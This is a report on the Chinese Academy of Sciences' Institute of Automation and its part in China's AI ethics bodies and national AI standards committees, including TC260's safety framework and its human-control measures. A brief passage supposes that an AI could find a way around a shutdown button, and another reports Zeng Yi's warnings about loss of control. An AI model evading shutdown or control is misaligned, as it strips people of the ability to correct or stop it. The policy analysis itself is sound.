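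CASIA has a much closer connection to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs. The centre's *Team* list has seven research fellows, all of whom work at CASIA, and five collaborating fellows from institutions abroad. CASIA therefore has a group working on AI ethics, not only Zeng.

Zeng's biographies do not mention any regulatory power or national government mandate for Beijing-AISI, although its name resembles those of government AI safety institutes in other countries. Its evaluations and guidance are therefore best read as the work of experts unless a ministry adopts them. The 2026 measures could give such an institute a larger role because they allow ministries and provincial authorities to set up ethics service centres at existing organisations, but they do not name any candidates.

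Zeng also holds posts at the World Internet Conference, an international organisation that grew out of China's annual internet conference in Wuzhen. He became deputy chair of its AI working group in 2023 and has co-chaired its specialised committee on AI since 2024, according to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*. The co-chair post lets him present his views to foreign companies and officials, but the conference cannot make Chinese law.

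Zeng has been unusually direct about catastrophic risk. On 18 July 2023, he briefed the United Nations Security Council at its first meeting on AI. He said AI could cause human extinction in the near term because people have not found a way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses, and in the long term because they have given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. He also said that current systems lack real understanding and that humans must keep responsibility for decisions about nuclear weapons.

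Zeng's speech goes well beyond the documents of the committees he sits on. The Principles, the Norms and the brain-computer interface guidelines do not mention extinction. TC260's AI safety framework comes closer because it covers loss of human control. The speech is good evidence of what a senior CASIA researcher believes, but it is not a statement of the Chinese government's position.

### How much weight experts carry

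In Matt Sheehan's 2023 study of how China makes AI rules, policy starts with real-world problems and passes through the Party's ideology and then a wider debate among scholars, think tanks and others, before Party and state bodies write the rules. A scientist in Zeng's position can give officials ideas and vocabulary, but officials decide what to use. Geopolitechs describes a similar division in the 2026 measures, which leave most ethical judgements to organisations while the state keeps final supervisory authority.

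The measures may also have moved some of that authority away from the bodies Zeng sits on. MOST still coordinates science ethics overall, but MIIT now leads on AI ethics, and the measures do not mention the national ethics committee or its AI subcommittee. The subcommittee can still advise MOST under the 2023 rules, and MIIT may informally consult the subcommittee's members.

Experts have more power over individual projects, because an ethics committee can stop research or make its leader change the plan. If Zeng's panel at CAS takes part in such decisions, it may give him more practical influence than his better-known national seats, though only over research within the academy.

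## What part does CASIA play in writing national AI standards?

CASIA plays a modest part in writing China's AI standards. It helped draft a 2021 national standard on software that responds to emotions, and one of its researchers, Zheng Enhao, sits on a ministry committee for humanoid robot standards. CASIA also reportedly joined the national AI standards subcommittee when that body started in 2020. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to MIIT, and companies such as Huawei and Alibaba have much larger roles.

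### Types of standard

A technical standard sets common terms, designs or test methods, so that buyers can, for example, compare two companies' products on the same scale. Five types matter for AI in China:

| Type | Code | Who issues it | Compulsory? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB | National standards authorities | Yes | How to label AI-generated content |
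| Voluntary national standard | GB/T | National standards authorities | No | Assessing how well an organisation manages AI risks |
| National guiding document | GB/Z | National standards authorities | No | How AI agents find and communicate with each other |
| Industry (or sector) standard | Varies | A ministry, such as MIIT | No | Benchmark tests for AI in robots |
| Group (or association) standard | T | An association | No | Trustworthiness of computer vision systems |

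The labelling standard fills in the details of a regulation. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration and three other bodies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content. The standard, in force since 1 September 2025, specifies how to do it, according to SESEC's *China's AI Policies, Regulations and Standards as of 2025* (2025). (SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standards work.)

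Voluntary standards can also support binding rules. Three voluntary standards on large AI models support China's regulations on generative AI, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). CESI describes them as a nationwide benchmark for checking that a model's performance, safety and service comply with the law. A company can legally ignore them, but it would then presumably need another way to show that its model complies.

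Experts at the same meeting said that the guiding documents on AI agents could become voluntary national standards after a trial phase, or even mandatory ones.

### From proposal to approval

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) decides whether to approve each proposed national standard. If SAC thinks a proposal is mainly about using AI in particular industries, its backers can only pursue it as an industry standard. This happens especially often in computer vision, one of CASIA's fields, according to SESEC's *The Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (2023). MIIT publishes its planned industry standards for comment before approving the projects. AI was the first heading in its March 2025 list, *2025 年第三批行业标准制修订计划（征求意见稿）* (2025).

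Companies, research institutes and universities then form a drafting group and write the text. They take it to a working group of the relevant technical committee, whose members can demand large changes. In July 2025, experts discussing three guiding documents on industrial AI models questioned their titles, key definitions, scope and structure, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). An organisation can therefore influence a standard without a seat on the committee.

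The drafters revise the text and release it for public comment. Some drafts also go through trials. SESEC reported, for example, that the standard on evaluating large models completed testing and validation before its technical review. SAC and the State Administration for Market Regulation issue final national standards, while MIIT approves industry standards in its own fields.

The standard on managing AI risks took more than three years to get through this process. It began as a group standard in 2022. By December 2023, the working group's secretariat had decided that this text was too limited to convert into a national standard and planned a completely new draft. The national version came out in October 2025. Its description of risk management comes from an international standard, but it has its own model for grading risks and a numerical method for assessing AI products.

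Guiding documents are usually quicker. The drafters of the three on industrial AI models planned to finish within nine months.

### Who does what

These are the main bodies:

- **TC28** is the national committee for information technology standards, covering fields such as databases, biometrics and AI. Its chair is a vice minister of MIIT.
- **SC42** is TC28's subcommittee for AI. It develops national standards and is the Chinese counterpart of the international AI standards committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. In July 2025 it had 62 expert members, 602 member organisations and 27 working groups.
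- **MIIT/TC1** develops industry standards for AI. Its remit includes risk prevention, safety governance and ethics, according to MIIT's plan for setting up the committee.
- **TC260** is the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It produced the labelling standard and also publishes guidance on AI safety.
- **CESI** runs the secretariats of TC28 and SC42, so it organises much of the work on national standards.

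MIIT/TC1 is the newest of these bodies. Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024) reported its creation in December 2024. A year later it had more than 800 member organisations, and 88 of its draft standards had passed working group review, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*. SESEC thought the committee might end up competing with SC42.

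The government sets priorities for all of them through national guides. The first, the Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020), called for early research on more than 20 key standards by 2021 and a basic system of AI standards by 2023. It divided the subject into eight parts, one of which, security and ethics, applied to the other seven. The technologies it covered included pattern recognition and brain-inspired computing, both CASIA specialities.

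The second guide, MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), focuses more on industry. It added a category for using AI to modernise manufacturing and other sectors, and set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. MOST, whose committees Xu Bo and Zeng Yi joined, was one of the five bodies that issued the first guide in 2020, but was not among the four that issued the second. This may have left the two men further from standards policy, although there is no evidence that either worked on the first guide.

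### CASIA on the committee lists

The earliest sign of CASIA's involvement is in a report on SC42's first meeting, held on 6 August 2020. Zhu (2020), in *SenseTime, Along with Huawei and Tencent, Joins the 'AI Committee'*, listed "the Institute of Automation" among the subcommittee's 48 members. This probably means CASIA, but it could be the Shenyang institute. Zhu also confused TC28 with a committee on educational technology. No newer membership list was found, so it is unclear whether CASIA still has a seat.

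CASIA's seat on MIIT's committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body, such as a robot) is much better documented. SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* has 76 names, including Zheng Enhao of CASIA at number 39. It lists the Shenyang institute separately, so the two can't be confused.

Under MIIT's founding plan, that committee proposes and drafts industry standards for humanoid robots, including their safety, components and use in settings such as factories and homes. Zheng is an ordinary member, so his seat gives CASIA a say in these standards but no special authority over them. Four of the five deputy chairs come from robot companies.

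CASIA has nobody on TC28, the parent committee. SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week* (2026) reported that the committee began a new term on 29 May 2026 with 114 members. The roster, SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization*, lists members from three other CAS institutes, which specialise in industrial AI, software and computing technology. Huang Tiejun of Peking University, who was on the Governance Expert Committee with Zeng, is also a member.

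The committee's chair called for more early research on standards for brain-inspired intelligence at the opening meeting. CASIA works on this, so its absence is somewhat surprising. But TC28 covers all of information technology, and a specialised institute could reasonably leave it to others and work through SC42 instead.

It is harder to tell whether CASIA is on MIIT/TC1. The committee started with 41 members, including executives from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei and academics from Peking and Tsinghua universities, according to Feng's *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members*. Feng did not mention CASIA but named only some members, and no full list has been found. The committee's chair, Zheng Zhiming, is a CAS academician, but that does not mean he works at CASIA.

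CASIA is also missing from the more than 50 organisations that contributed to CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)*. This is weak evidence that CASIA plays a small role, because the white paper is an overview of the field, not a standard.

Neither Xu nor Zeng appears on the TC28 or humanoid robot rosters. On the available evidence, the people at CASIA who work on standards are different from those who advise on policy and ethics.

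### The affective computing standard

The best evidence that CASIA has written a standard is *GB/T 40691-2021*, a voluntary national standard on affective computing (software that recognises and responds to people's emotions). It was issued on 11 October 2021 and took effect on 1 May 2022. TC28 proposed the standard and was responsible for it.

The standard provides a general model of how such software works, in five parts. Suppose a customer calls a company's automated helpline and is getting angry:

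1. The software needs a way to represent emotions, either as separate categories such as "happy" and "fearful" or as points along several dimensions.
2. It collects data on the caller's emotions, in this case from their voice.
3. It uses the data to recognise that the caller is angry.
4. It decides how to respond, taking the context into account.
5. It expresses a suitable emotion in return, for example by speaking more calmly.

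The standard gives developers a common vocabulary and design, which makes it easier to describe and combine their products. But it has no sections on accuracy tests, privacy or when software should not try to read someone's emotions, so it contributes more to engineering than to AI safety or ethics.

The preface lists CASIA fourth among about 30 drafting organisations, after the CAS Institute of Software, CESI and a Shanghai technology company. Others include the CAS Institute of Psychology, the speech technology company iFlytek and the robot maker UBTECH. Tao Jianhua, then a researcher at CASIA, is listed seventh among the 38 individual drafters.

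The order suggests that CASIA had a substantial role but did not lead the work. The preface does not list who wrote which part, so Tao may have drafted whole sections or mainly commented on other people's text.

At least nine of the 38 names also appear among the contributors to CESI's 2021 white paper, but Tao's does not. CESI and its regular partners seem to work on many documents together, while CASIA may join mainly when a standard requires the institute's expertise.

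### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 is the standards body that has dealt most directly with catastrophic risks. It released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024 to promote a shared approach to AI safety among governments, companies, researchers and others. The framework, which is guidance rather than a mandatory standard, sets out principles, a classification of risks, technical measures against them and safety guidelines. It mainly concerns the private sector, according to AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024).

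Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It classifies risks in more detail and adds principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). China Daily reported that it also adds a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control.

Under the new version, developers should build in human control at critical stages, so that people always have the final say. For extreme situations, the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. An appendix on trustworthy AI calls for aligning AI with human values. The framework also covers misuse, including the danger that AI could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

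These measures are more specific than the 2021 Norms' general requirement of human control. They leave a difficult technical problem unsolved, because a shutdown button is useful only if someone notices the danger in time and the AI has not found a way around the button.

It is unknown whether CASIA or Zeng's Beijing-AISI contributed to either version of the framework. Jiang (2025) reports in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* that China's national computer emergency response centre developed version 2.0 with AI institutions, research institutes and companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the acknowledgments include leading laboratories and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei. Either of Zeng's institutions would fit that description, but neither account mentions them. Zeng shares the framework's concern with loss of control, but so do many other AI safety researchers.

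### CESI and the companies

CESI has influence at almost every stage. Besides running the two secretariats, it leads SC42's working group on basic standards, with deputies from Tsinghua University and the telecoms company ZTE, according to SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Basic Standards Working Group*. CESI staff also serve as convenor and secretary of one of the international AI committee's working groups.

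CESI, which hosts SC42's secretariat, is also close to policymaking. SC42 helped MIIT prepare the 2024 national guide, which now directs SC42's own work, and helped MOST draft ethical guidelines for AI research. A secretariat cannot approve a national standard by itself, but it can influence which proposals get attention and how quickly they progress.

Companies lead much of the drafting. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud have been prominent in a project to rate how well businesses use AI. Alibaba Cloud staff are the main drafters of a proposed national standard on the risks of generative AI, and contribute to an international standard on the same subject. In December 2025 they planned to use the international standard's framework but substantially change its technical requirements to suit China. Most of the Chinese experts at a meeting on the proposal supported it, and many wanted to publish the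 national standard before the international one was finished.

According to the membership lists, You Fang, who heads Huawei's standardisation department, is on TC28, MIIT/TC1 and the humanoid robot committee. CASIA has only one confirmed seat across all three.

Companies have strong reasons to invest in writing standards, since a standard based on their technology can save them from redesigning products and give them an advantage over rivals. CASIA has less to gain commercially, but its research is useful for standards in specialised fields such as emotion recognition and robotics.

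CASIA's role is probably larger than its committee seats suggest. Hundreds of organisations can take part in SC42's working groups, and CASIA may have helped with other standards through these groups. The prefaces of published standards name the drafting organisations, so they would be the best place to check, but there is no known public count of those that name CASIA.
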